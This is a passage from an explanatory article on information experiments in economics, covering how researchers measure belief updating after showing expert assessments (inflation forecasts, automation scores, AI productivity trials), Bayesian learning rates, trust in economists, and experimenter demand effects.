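# Do expert assessments correct misperceptions and change economic behaviour? Evidence from information experiments

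## How an information experiment works

An information experiment is a randomised study in which some participants receive a piece of information and others receive none or a different piece. Researchers ask everyone what they believe, show the information, ask again, and then look at what people want, plan or do. Economists have run such studies on topics including inflation, immigration, college majors and tax evasion. In many of them, the information is an expert assessment, meaning a figure or judgement from specialists or from a procedure they designed, such as a professional forecaster's estimate of recession risk.

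The method assumes that people's decisions depend on their preferences, constraints and beliefs. Researchers can change what people believe about the wages a diploma brings or about a recession, even though they cannot raise those wages or start a recession. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), a survey of the method, describes two uses for this. Some studies examine how people form beliefs, and others change a belief to find out how it affects behaviour.

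### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a survey finds that workers who expect machines to take over most of their tasks also sign up for more training. The belief may have led them to train. But these workers may also be younger, have employers who push training, or like learning new software, and any of these could explain the extra training (omitted variables). The training may also have caused the belief, by teaching them what machines can do (reverse causality). And careless survey answers can make any link harder to detect (measurement error). Roth and Wohlfart (2018), in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, name all three problems as weaknesses of correlational evidence.

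The choice of a college major shows why the first problem is hard to solve. Fuster and Zafar (2022), in *Survey Experiments on Economic Expectations*, consider a researcher who wants to know how much expected earnings affect that choice. The researcher has each student's expected earnings in every major and the student's stated chance of graduating in it. Regressing the stated chance on expected earnings gives the right answer only if a student's taste for a subject is unrelated to the pay the student expects from it, which is rarely the case. Interviewing the same students again a year or two later allows the researcher to subtract tastes that stayed fixed, but tastes change over that time. They have little time to change within one survey session, so the researcher provides new information during the session and compares students' answers before and after.

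Researchers can also study news events, such as elections and surprise central bank announcements, that shift people's outlook. Fuster and Zafar note that such events strongly affect general sentiment but have less effect on specific expectations, and that it is often unclear which expectation changed. However, these events are closer to how people come across information in ordinary life.

An information experiment randomly assigns who sees a figure, so the group that sees it and the group that does not have, on average, the same ages, employers and tastes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2024) argue that if people who revised their inflation expectations because of the information then spend differently from those who never received it, the changed expectations caused the difference in spending. But who believes the figure is not random. Within the informed group, people who revise their expectations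 a lot may still differ in other ways from people who revise little, so the safe comparison is between everyone who was shown the figure and everyone who was not.

### The sequence

Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, and Fuster and Zafar describe nearly the same sequence of events. A hypothetical worker can illustrate it.

The researchers first measure the prior, the belief a participant holds before seeing the information. They ask the worker what share of their tasks machines could do, and the worker says 30%. Coibion (2025) also asks about planned decisions at this stage, so suppose the worker reports a 20% chance of taking a training course in the next year.

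The prior matters because one figure can be news in opposite directions. An expert estimate of 70% should push this worker's answer up, and should push down the answer of a colleague who said 90%. It also helps to explain a belief that does not budge. Either the figure has no bearing on that belief, or the person already knew it, and without the prior a researcher cannot tell which. (Distrust of the figure would look the same, as Fuster and Zafar add.)

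Next, a computer randomly assigns participants to groups. In some designs, the comparison group receives no information on the subject and is called a passive control group. Vilfort and Zhang give the example of Jäger and colleagues, who told a random part of a sample of German workers what similar workers earn on average and told the rest nothing. In other designs, an active control group receives a different piece of information, or signal, from the researchers. Roth and Wohlfart showed half of their American participants a recession forecast from a very optimistic professional and the other half a forecast from a very pessimistic one.

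The worker is in the informed group and reads that experts put the figure at 70% for jobs like theirs. Haaland and colleagues advise keeping this message short and neutral, perhaps with a chart that compares the participant's own answer with the new figure. The worker then answers the question again and now says 40%. This belief after the signal is called the posterior. Participants in the control group answer the same question at the same point, without having seen any information.

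The researchers then ask about preferences and plans. They might ask about support for a retraining subsidy, or repeat the question about the course, to which the worker now gives a 23% chance. These answers are stated outcomes. Recorded outcomes are what people did, as shown by registers, transactions, clicks or later reports of past behaviour. Researchers can also record an outcome during the experiment by offering a choice with money at stake. Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of 500 Saudi men how many other men support women working outside the home. The men could then sign their wives up for a job-matching service if they gave up a cash bonus. The sign-up rate was 23.5% without the information and 32% with it, according to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026).

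Many studies contact the same people again, usually one to eight weeks later. This follow-up can show whether the new belief lasted and whether participants did what they had planned. A longer wait is a harder test, but fewer participants respond.

### Asking for a belief

All the steps after the first depend on how the researchers ask the question. The table shows the common question formats as the invented worker might see them.

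| Format | Question | Answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal scale | How much of your job could machines do? | "A little" | People mean different things by the same words |
| Point estimate | What share of your tasks could machines do? | 30% | Leaves no room for doubt |
| Stated confidence | How sure are you of that answer? | "Not very sure" | A rough scale, hard to compare across people |
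| Probability | What is the chance that machines could do more than 60% of your tasks? | 10% | Many people find probabilities difficult |
| Distribution over bins | Divide 100 points among 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100% | 20, 55, 15, 10, 0 | Slow and tiring, and the choice of bins sways the answers |

Verbal scales make it hard to predict how information should change a belief. Haaland and colleagues give the example of telling Americans that immigrants make up 12% of the population. Someone who had called the immigrant share "high" might have had 10% in mind, or 30%, so the researcher cannot tell whether their estimate should rise or fall. Asking for a number solves this, and also asking how confident respondents are separates someone who firmly believes the share is 30% from someone who is guessing.

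A less obvious flaw of point estimates is that researchers tend to read them as the average of everything the person thinks possible, while the person may be giving the most likely value or the midpoint. In the table, the worker's most likely bin centres on 30%, but the average across all five bins, taking the middle of each, is 33%. The difference matters when a study changes question format partway through. In a large experiment on inflation, Coibion and colleagues asked for a distribution before the signal and a single number after it, which avoids asking people the same question twice. With the invented worker, that switch would make a move from 30% to 40% look like a move from 33% to 40%. Fuster and Zafar consider it unsettled whether to repeat a question or change it.

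Where precision is important, Haaland and colleagues suggest asking for the same belief in several formats, though this makes the survey longer and duller. Researchers can add open-ended questions to find out what comes to mind without prompting from answer options. Some also pay participants for accurate answers. In several studies, payment narrows the gap between partisans on political facts, but it does little on most other subjects. It can also lead participants to look up the answers online, in which case their responses don't show what they believed.

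### Learning rate and pass-through

Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, represents the experiment as a chain in which assignment determines the signal, the signal changes the belief, and the belief changes the outcome. Two numbers describe the last two links.

The learning rate is the share of the gap between prior and signal that a participant closes. For the worker it is

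(40 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.25.

A rate of 0 means the worker ignored the signal, and a rate of 1 means the worker adopted it. The rate is also the weight the worker puts on the signal, because the posterior is a weighted average of the old belief and the signal: 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40.

This second reading connects the learning rate to Bayes' rule, the standard theory of how to combine evidence. If the worker's uncertainty and the signal's error both follow a normal distribution, the best weight on the signal is

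variance of the prior / (variance of the prior + variance of the signal).

People should update their beliefs less when they are sure of their own view and more when they trust the source. An updating rate of 0.25 is consistent with a worker who treats the expert figure as having three times the variance of their own estimate. This may be reasonable rather than stubborn, because the experts assessed a type of job and the worker knows one particular job in detail.

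In the studies that Haaland and colleagues tabulated, the immediate learning rate runs from 0.08 to 0.88, which covers nearly the whole range. The lowest rate comes from students who saw what graduates in each major earn and then revised their own expected earnings. Among the highest are the rates for people who received statistics on the cost of living in particular cities. The difference makes sense because average earnings are only indirect evidence about one's own future pay, whereas the cost-of-living statistics were almost exactly what participants had been asked to estimate.

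Nobody estimates a learning rate from one person. Part of any revision would have happened without the signal, because people think harder the second time or correct a typing error. Researchers therefore run a regression on both groups:

posterior − prior = β₀ + β₁ (informed × gap) + β₂ informed + β₃ gap + error.

Here "gap" is the signal minus the prior, and "informed" equals 1 for people who saw the signal and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β₃ measures drift towards the signal among people who never saw it, and β₁ is the learning rate. Suppose control workers who started at 30% answer 32% when asked again. They have closed 2 of the 40 points, or 0.05 of the gap, without seeing the signal. Informed workers who moved from 30% to 40% closed 0.25 of the gap, which the simple calculation treats as their learning rate. Subtracting the drift of 0.05 lowers it to 0.20.

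Pass-through is the change in a preference, plan or action for each unit of change in belief. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2024) say that estimating it requires data on individual expectations, a source of change in those expectations from outside the person, and data on later decisions. The worker's belief rose by 10 percentage points and their chance of taking a course rose by 3, so the pass-through is 0.3, ignoring any drift in the control group.

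Multiplying along the chain gives the effect of being shown the figure, which economists call the reduced-form effect:

gap × learning rate × pass-through = 40 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3 points.

Because the effect is a product, a small result is hard to interpret on its own. A three-point effect could come from a small initial error, from distrust of the experts, or from a belief that has little effect on training. If the worker had accepted the 70% outright, the same pass-through would have produced 12 points. A more credible source would therefore help in this case, but it would make no difference if the pass-through were zero.

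Pass-through also varies from person to person, and Balla-Elliott argues that it tends to be lower among the people whose beliefs change most. A homeowner whose refinancing depends on house prices has good reason to look them up beforehand, so a researcher's figure barely changes that homeowner's belief. The large revisions come from people who never looked prices up, often because little in their lives depended on them.

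### Movement, accuracy and conduct

Reports of these experiments often conflate changes in beliefs, improvements in their accuracy, and changes in behaviour. Beliefs can change without becoming more accurate, and more accurate beliefs may not change what people do.

The average belief can stay the same even when every participant's belief changes. Suppose workers move a quarter of the way toward a signal of 70% (a learning rate of 0.25). A worker who started at 50% goes to 55%, and one who started at 90% goes to 85%. Both are now closer to the signal, but their average is still 70%. Haaland and colleagues point to an experiment by Cruces and colleagues (2013), in which some participants had overestimated their place in the income distribution and others had underestimated it. Correct information moves the two groups' beliefs in opposite directions, so any effects on their political views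 can also cancel out in the average.

The learning rate measures movement towards the signal, so it measures correction only if the signal is right. For last year's inflation, an official statistic is a fair benchmark, and the distance between it and a person's answer is a misperception. There is no benchmark yet for a forecast. If machines could in fact do 25% of the invented worker's tasks, the experiment increased the worker's error from 5 to 15 percentage points, even though the learning rate was still 0.25. In Roth and Wohlfart's experiment, the two groups saw contradictory forecasts. This design can show how fear of a recession affects people's plans, but not that anyone ended up better informed.

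Behaviour is the hardest of the three to show an effect on. Haaland and colleagues find that effects on attitudes and behaviour are typically much smaller than effects on beliefs. In one of their examples, Alesina and colleagues raised participants' estimate of the chance that a poor child stays poor by 9.7 percentage points, but views on policy hardly changed on average. The invented worker's 23% is only a plan. An enrolment record would be better evidence, but a study that ended with the survey would not have one.

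### How the method spread

Several early studies in development and health economics measured how information changed behaviour. Madajewicz and colleagues (2007) studied households in Bangladesh that learned whether their wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic, and many switched to safer water. Most research of this kind did not measure beliefs, so it was unclear why one campaign worked and another failed. Jensen (2010) measured both beliefs and behaviour. He found that eighth-graders in the Dominican Republic underestimated how much secondary school would raise their earnings, and he told some of them the measured returns. Months later, those students' estimates had risen, and over four years they completed 0.2 to 0.3 more years of schooling than those who were not told.

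Other fields took up the design in the following decade. Political economists used it to study redistribution, and Kuziemko and colleagues (2015) were among the first to survey participants again weeks later. Macroeconomists followed, starting with inflation expectations, which are central to their models and on which policymakers had said evidence was lacking. Armantier and colleagues (2016) showed households either past price changes or professional forecasts. Coibion and colleagues later tested eight different messages on nearly 20,000 people and linked their answers to data on their purchases. Haaland and colleagues counted the information experiments in twelve leading economics journals and found a strong rise from 2010 onwards.

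As information experiments became more common, researchers used different methods, and their results were hard to compare. *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, which reviews the methodological questions, first appeared as a working paper (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2020). The published version (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) recommends common practice on five matters: measuring beliefs, designing the information, measuring how beliefs change, dealing with distortions such as participants' wish to please the researcher, and recruiting from online panels. It also gives guidance on sample size. The 2021 version recommends at least 700 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and 1,000 if the researchers expect to lose 30% of them before a follow-up. Large samples matter because experiments often change beliefs but find no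 effect on behaviour, and a small sample cannot distinguish a true zero from an effect too small to detect.

The standard design is least suited to studying stories and other information without numbers, and the role of attention in forming expectations. An update by Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, addresses both. The larger gap, already identified in the 2021 survey, was that economists did not yet know why changed beliefs alter behaviour a great deal in some areas of life and hardly at all in others.

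## Expert assessments as information, and how far people believe them

Researchers who run information experiments usually take the expert figure from a panel of forecasters or a government institute, or adapt ratings that other researchers have published. The method used to produce the figure determines what it means and how often it is wrong.

### How the figures are made

Forecasts of inflation and recession come from questionnaires. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, for example, runs a quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters among economists at banks, consultancies and universities. Each forecaster gives figures for inflation and growth, and the probability that output will fall in the current quarter and each of the next four. Forecasters may use a statistical model, their own judgement or both. An experimenter can show participants the panel's average or, as Roth and Wohlfart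 did, one forecaster's view.

Such forecasts have missed badly at important moments. In early 2021, the Philadelphia panel expected American consumer prices to rise by a little over 2% that year, and they rose by about 7%. The panel's recession forecasts are harder to judge. In late 2022, it put the chance of a fall in output in the following quarter at nearly one in two, and output grew. That doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because an event with a probability just under one half is more likely not to happen. Only a long run of such forecasts can show whether the probabilities were sound.

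Figures on automation come from lists of tasks. The Job-Futuromat is a tool from the Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. It covers about 4,000 occupations, and researchers have shown its scores to German workers and employers. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, explain how it works. An expert database lists the core tasks of each occupation. For each task, the tool records whether a computer or a computer-controlled machine could do it fully automatically with current technology. The score is

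automatability = (core tasks that machines could do / all core tasks) × 100.

In November 2024, the scores for four jobs in tax offices were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors.

The formula counts tasks without weighting them by hours. An occupation scores 80% if machines could do four of its five core tasks. But if the fifth task, advising clients, fills half the week, machines could take over only half of the working time. The formula avoids this problem by assuming that workers perform every core task equally often. It also treats each task as all or nothing, so a task that machines could almost do counts as zero.

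Brüll and colleagues defend the 100% score for tax clerks by noting that software for bookkeeping, payroll and VAT filing existed before generative AI. They also stress that the score measures what is technically feasible, while regulation, demand and how firms organise work affect what is actually automated. Employment has grown more slowly on average in high-scoring occupations, but some of them have still grown.

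The third kind of figure comes partly from a language model. Eloundou and colleagues used both human raters and GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, to rate how much such models could speed up work activities. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard adapted one of these measures for a survey of Danish workers in November 2023. The time saving on a task is "large" if ChatGPT can halve the time an average worker needs and a reviewer could not tell the result from unassisted work. Otherwise, it is "small or no".

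Humlum and Vestergaard first reproduced the GPT ratings, with small changes, for detailed job duties in O*NET, an American database of occupations. They compared the results with their own ratings of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Then they picked 11 occupations and, for each, searched every possible set of six tasks for one whose average ratings matched those of the whole occupation. They rated the resulting 66 tasks by hand, found that their ratings all matched GPT's, and checked the ratings with Danish industry specialists and technology experts. GPT also drafted the short explanations that participants saw, and the researchers reviewed them.

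Agreement on all 66 tasks shows that people and GPT applied the definition in the same way, but none of these steps involved timing a worker. The cut-off means that even a worker who saves 40% of the time on a task should answer "small or no". The ratings also describe GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, so they were bound to go out of date quickly.

### When a gap is a misperception

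How much people appear to misperceive the risk of automation can depend heavily on which expert estimate is used as the benchmark. In a well-known estimate, Frey and Osborne (2013) put 47% of American workers in occupations at high risk, defined as a probability of automation above 70%. Machine-learning researchers had labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended those labels to 702 occupations.

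Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people with the same job title do different things, and that many of them spend time on tasks that are hard to automate. They combined Frey and Osborne's ratings with survey data on individual workers' tasks, kept the 70% threshold, and arrived at 9% for the United States. If a participant guesses 25%, a researcher who uses Frey and Osborne's higher estimate records a large underestimate, while one who uses the 9% estimate records a large overestimate. If the participant then moves to 35%, the first researcher reports a correction and the second reports a larger error. Neither estimate had a firm date by which anyone could check it.

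A gap can also appear because the participant and the experts answered different questions. The Job-Futuromat describes current technology. Brüll and colleagues' account of the survey says that employers estimated what could be automated as of 2024, which matches the Job-Futuromat, but their introduction describes the same beliefs as being about the next decade. If employers were thinking of the next decade, an answer below the expert score would be a more serious underestimate, since technology will improve. If they were thinking of how much work an office like theirs would actually hand over to software, an answer of 50% for tax clerks might be accurate.

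The Danish survey handled this better because workers answered the same question as the expert raters, in the same words and about the same average worker, before answering separately about themselves. Workers and experts agreed on the ranking of 78% of the tasks. The remaining differences are more likely to be real disagreements about what ChatGPT could do, although they don't show who was right.

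### A forecast tested by a trial

Researchers can rarely compare an expert assessment of AI with a measurement of exactly the same thing. One exception is a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they already knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

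The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers expected a cut of 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

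Suppose a researcher had shown the programmers the machine-learning experts' forecast of 38% before the trial, and the programmers had moved halfway towards it. Their expected saving would have risen from 24% to 31%, and their error relative to the measured result would have grown from 43 to 50 percentage points. In an information experiment that used the forecast as its benchmark, this would have counted as a partly corrected misperception.

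The trial was small, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so it is better evidence that AI slowed the programmers down than of how much. The setting was also unusual, because the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Becker and colleagues note that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. But the forecasters knew about the setting, so their error was not due to a lack of information about it.

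METR's result soon became dated. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that had most to gain. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off.

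Other methods give larger estimates. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff did AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster in January 2026, and treated this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers that spring, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. Value may have risen less than speed because people used AI for extra tasks that were quick to do but not worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value. They may have lowered their answers because they knew that programmers in the first trial had overestimated the benefit, but the survey had no control group to test this.

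The newest measurement, from the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models. Participants used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 to make the same piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI, but it shows how fast the tools are changing. The experts' figure of 39% was far too high for those programmers in early 2025, and it may be too low for many programmers now. Experimenters who show participants such a figure therefore need to state its date and setting.

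### How much weight a signal deserves

Participants usually know little about a figure's history, but they may still suspect that it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, that suspicion should lower the weight they put on it:

posterior = (1 − w) × prior + w × signal,

where w, the weight on the signal, is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's and the signal's variances. The signal's actual precision matters only if the person knows about it.

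Suppose two people both expect inflation of 6% and then see a professional forecast of 3%. Both think such forecasts typically miss by 1.5 percentage points (standard deviation 1.5, variance 2.25). The first person is unsure of their 6% estimate, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The second follows prices closely and is more certain, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

Unsure person: w = 9 / (9 + 2.25) = 0.80, so posterior = 0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 3 = 3.6%.

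Confident person: w = 1 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.31, so posterior = 0.69 × 6 + 0.31 × 3 = 5.1%.

They trust the forecaster equally, yet one revises by 2.4 points and the other by 0.9. A low learning rate is therefore not enough to show distrust. If both had thought that forecasts typically miss by 3 points, they would have moved less:

| Confidence in the 6% | Posterior if forecasts miss by 1.5 points | Posterior if forecasts miss by 3 points |
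|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Confident | 5.1% | 5.7% |

The first forecast also makes people more certain of their new belief. The unsure person's standard deviation falls from 3 to about 1.3 points, so a second, independent forecast of equal quality would get a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.80. Repeating expert information should therefore have less and less effect, even on people who fully accept it.

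Suspecting a slant is different from suspecting random error. Suppose the unsure person believes that official forecasters always forecast inflation 1 percentage point too low. They then read the 3% forecast as 4% and arrive at 0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 4 = 4.4%. A researcher who knows only the 3% would calculate a learning rate of (6 − 4.4) / (6 − 3) = 0.53, and might conclude that the person considers forecasts unreliable. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to ask how large an error participants expect from the source, and in which direction.

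When participants see an established fact, Haaland and colleagues treat the posterior belief mainly as a measure of whether participants noticed and trusted the fact. When participants see a forecast, the posterior also shows how informative they find it.

Updating in some experiments fits this theory. In *Learning About Trade* (She, 2023), a nationally representative sample of Americans received expert information about the economic consequences of trade, and their beliefs became more accurate in a way consistent with Bayes' rule. The German employers in *Beliefs about Bots* revised their estimates more for tax clerks than for tax advisors, which could mean that they were surer about their own profession. But these are lenient tests unless the researchers also measure confidence, because almost any partial move towards a signal fits the formula for some value of w.

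### Comparing sources

If people weigh signals by their perceived precision, the source should matter. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber tested this with nearly 20,000 Americans in the experiment with eight messages about inflation. Some participants read the Federal Reserve policy committee's statement from a meeting, others read a news article about the meeting, and others learned only the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target. On average, the full statement changed inflation expectations about as much as the target alone, and the news article changed them about half as much.

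Lower trust in newspapers could explain the difference. But the article also used different words and put the emphasis elsewhere, so the comparison does not isolate the source. That the bare target worked as well as the full statement suggests that most readers took away a single number. (Effects on their spending are a separate matter.)

Other researchers have told the public what economists agree on. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, put 19 policy statements to a panel of 41 economists at leading universities and to representative samples of about 1,000 American households. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. The gap was still 30 points between the economists and Democrats who trusted markets, whose general political views resembled the economists' own. The gap tended to be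 widest where the economists agreed most with one another. For example, 93% of the economists but only 23% of the public thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars.

Sapienza and Zingales tested whether the public simply did not know the experts' view. In one wave of the survey, they added the words "Nearly all economic experts agree that" to three statements, then compared the answers with those from a wave without these words.

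| Statement | Public agreement without the experts' view | With the experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is better than car standards | 23% | 26% |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement made Americans better off | 46% | 51% |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 42% |

The message closed about a twentieth of the gap between the public and economists on the carbon tax, and about a tenth on the trade agreement. With samples of about 1,000, chance can easily produce a difference of up to four points, so opinion on the carbon tax may not have changed at all. The fall on stock prices is too large for chance to explain easily. The formula cannot explain it either, since a weight between 0 and 1 never moves anyone away from a signal. Perhaps the experts' agreement made some people suspicious. But the two waves took place at different times and the researchers did not randomise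 within them, so something else may have changed. They also did not measure each person's prior.

Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, attributed consensus views on five economic issues to different groups. Learning what economists thought had small to moderate effects on Americans' opinions, with smaller effects on symbolic issues than on technical ones. People responded more to a consensus attributed to a general sample of people than to one attributed to economists.

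*Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (economist) Opinion* (Meyers, 2019) repeated the test with a before-and-after design. In the first of five studies, 204 Americans rated their agreement with two statements, one on the benefits of trade with China and one on the gold standard. They then saw a distribution of opinions, attributed at random to either professional economists or the general public, and rated the statements again. Participants in both groups moved towards the consensus. The shift was not detectably larger when the opinions were attributed to economists, although a study with about 100 people per group could miss a modest difference.

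General distrust of experts does not explain these results well. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found that average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, above the midpoint. Economists may be an exception. Johnston and Ballard describe Americans' trust in them as tepid, and *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, a recent comparison from Economics Observatory, still finds topics on which economists agree with one another but the public does not share their view.

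### Is it a mistake to discount experts?

Sapienza and Zingales offer evidence that some of the public's resistance to expert opinion is reasonable. Most respondents knew that fuel standards also had a cost, since 70% expected them to raise car prices. Economists who prefer a carbon tax tend to assume that the government will return the revenue fairly to taxpayers. The researchers therefore asked supporters of the standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut their other taxes to compensate. Only 17% said yes. Of the rest, 51% did not trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they did not trust experts.

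These people could accept the economists' analysis and still reject the policy, because the expert statement was about a carbon tax with a fair rebate and they were judging the tax they expected to get. Consistent with this, trust in government predicted support for the carbon tax among the public but not among the economists.

Experts' judgements may also depend on more than evidence. *Are economists overconfident*, a study of a panel of American economists, starts from the view that experts' stated certainty should reflect agreement in the discipline and their own expertise, not their ideology. *Who Said or What Said*, an experiment with economists in 19 countries, suggests that ideology does affect their opinions. According to the researchers' summary in Evonomics, just over 2,400 economists judged 15 quotations attributed at random to different people, and their views of the same words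 depended strongly on the name attached. This is not always bias, because knowing the author can help a reader interpret a sentence. But the result gives the public some grounds for suspecting economists of a political slant.

One explanation is that many people discount experts because they overrate their own knowledge. Meyers tested this in the later studies. In the second study, 399 participants first had to explain in detail how trade with China affects the American economy, an exercise that tends to show people they understand less than they thought. They then revised their opinions much more when the consensus came from economists than when it came from the public.

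In the third study, with 401 people, some participants explained how recycling works in an American city instead. The economists' consensus again had more influence, and the topic of the explanation made no detectable difference. Well-founded distrust does not easily explain this result, because trying to explain recycling doesn't teach people how reliable economists are. The result is consistent with the exercise making people less confident in their priors and so raising w.

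These two studies had no control group of their own. Meyers preregistered the last two studies, extended them to five economic issues, and included a control condition in the fifth study. Participants in that condition again gave economists no more weight than they gave the public. Across the last two studies combined, the extra influence of economists was more than twice as strong among people who had confronted their lack of knowledge.

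The updating formula does not fully explain these results, because less confidence in the prior should also make people listen more to the public, yet the public's view had no detectable effect in the third study. More importantly, Meyers measured deference to experts, which improves a belief only when the experts are right. If METR's programmers had felt more ignorant and given the forecasters more weight, their estimates would have been further from the measured result.

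Johnston and Ballard offer a different argument against the view that people are right to discount expert assessments. On symbolic issues, people used their trust or distrust of economists to support the opinions they already held. Some of this can be reasonable, since a surprising claim is a reason to doubt its source. But people who consider economists reliable only when economists agree with them are no longer using expert assessments to test their own beliefs.

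The defence is therefore strong for a policy recommendation that rests on unstated assumptions, or for a forecast about a fast-changing technology, but much weaker for last year's inflation rate, where the official statistic measures what participants were asked to estimate. Most participants in Meyers's first study also said they trusted economists when making their own economic decisions. They may have seen no conflict in this, because an economist can advise on how to do something without settling whether the country should do it.

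## What can make the results misleading

The invented worker raised their answer from 30% to 40% after seeing the expert figure of 70%. That rise may have causes other than learning. The worker may have wanted to please the researchers, the number 70 may have stuck in their mind, or a chatbot may have written the answer. Even if the worker did learn something, they may have signed up for training because the message frightened them, not because of the belief that the researchers measured.

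### Answers meant to please

An experimenter demand effect occurs when participants change their answers to fit what they think the researchers want. Information experiments are prone to this because cooperative participants who see a figure that contradicts their first answer can guess that they are supposed to revise their answer towards it. Participants in a passive control group see no such figure, so random assignment does not cancel out the effect.

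Researchers can't observe how people would have answered if they had no wish to please. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, therefore deliberately strengthened the pressure to please. They told some participants that the researchers expected a high answer and others that the researchers expected a low one. The method assumes that people want to help the researchers rather than defy them, and that these open hints are stronger than any that an ordinary study gives by accident. If both assumptions hold, the average answer people would have given without any pressure lies between the averages of the two groups.

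De Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, with about 19,000 online participants. The weak hint said only that the researchers expected people to work, invest or give more (or less) than they normally would. Answers under the "more" and "less" versions differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. The gap was close to zero for unpaid effort and 0.29 when people decided how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them. With a strong hint, which said participants would be doing the researchers a favour, the average gap was 0.6 and the largest was 1.06.

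The same hints can put limits on a treatment effect. Suppose informed workers report a 23% chance of taking a course and control workers 20%, an effect of 3 points. The researchers repeat the study with hints:

| Group | Downward hint | No hint | Upward hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 22% | 23% | 25% |
| Control | 19% | 20% | 21% |

The smallest effect consistent with these answers is 22 − 21 = 1 point, and the largest is 25 − 19 = 6 points. Since both are above zero, a wish to please cannot explain the whole result (leaving sampling error aside). When de Quidt and colleagues applied this method to the effect of pay on effort, the weak hints gave bounds of about 0.07 standard deviations, or 11% of the effect. Even with the strong hints, the lower limit stayed above zero.

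One study concluded that demand effects are probably modest in typical experiments. They matter less when the effect being measured is as large as the effect of pay on effort, but information experiments often look for a change in preferences of about 0.15 standard deviations, hardly more than the average gap that a weak hint produced in the study. The study's 11 tasks were also games and choices, not opinion surveys, and most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, according to a World Bank summary.

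Mummolo and Peterson (2019) provide evidence closer to information experiments. They used similar hints in survey experiments on free speech, partisan news and racial bias in hiring. In the hiring study, some participants read that the researchers expected applicants with typically white names to get more interviews, and others read the opposite. The hints again had modest effects, as they did in Roth and Wohlfart's survey on the economy. Haaland and colleagues still advise checking for such effects, because they could be larger on sensitive subjects.

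One remedy is to measure the outcome in a setting that participants do not connect with the experiment, as Haaland and Roth did with a disguised follow-up survey. They worked with a market research company whose members regularly receive survey invitations, and the new invitation mentioned only the pay and the length. The follow-up had a different consent form, asked for age and income as if for the first time, and asked about unrelated subjects before the relevant ones. It contained no expert figure, so the informed group had no more reason than the control group to give a particular answer, unless participants recognised the subject from the experiment.

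Participants may say they support a cause to please the researcher, but they are less likely to give up money for it, so outcomes that involve real money are less prone to such demand effects. The effects disappear almost entirely when researchers measure outcomes with registers or transaction records and participants do not know they are in a study. Otherwise, researchers can give participants another reason for seeing the figure. If they pay a bonus for accurate prior estimates, for example, they can present the figure as feedback on whether the participant earned it. They can also ask at the end what participants thought the study was about. When Allcott and Taubinsky did so in an experiment on light bulbs, guesses varied widely within each group, so a shared wish to please is unlikely to have pushed answers in one direction.

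### Copied numbers and careless answers

A person who has just read "70%" may answer the next question with a higher number without having learned anything. Psychologists call this anchoring. If anchoring caused half of the 10-point rise in the worker's answer, the true learning rate would be 0.125 instead of 0.25.

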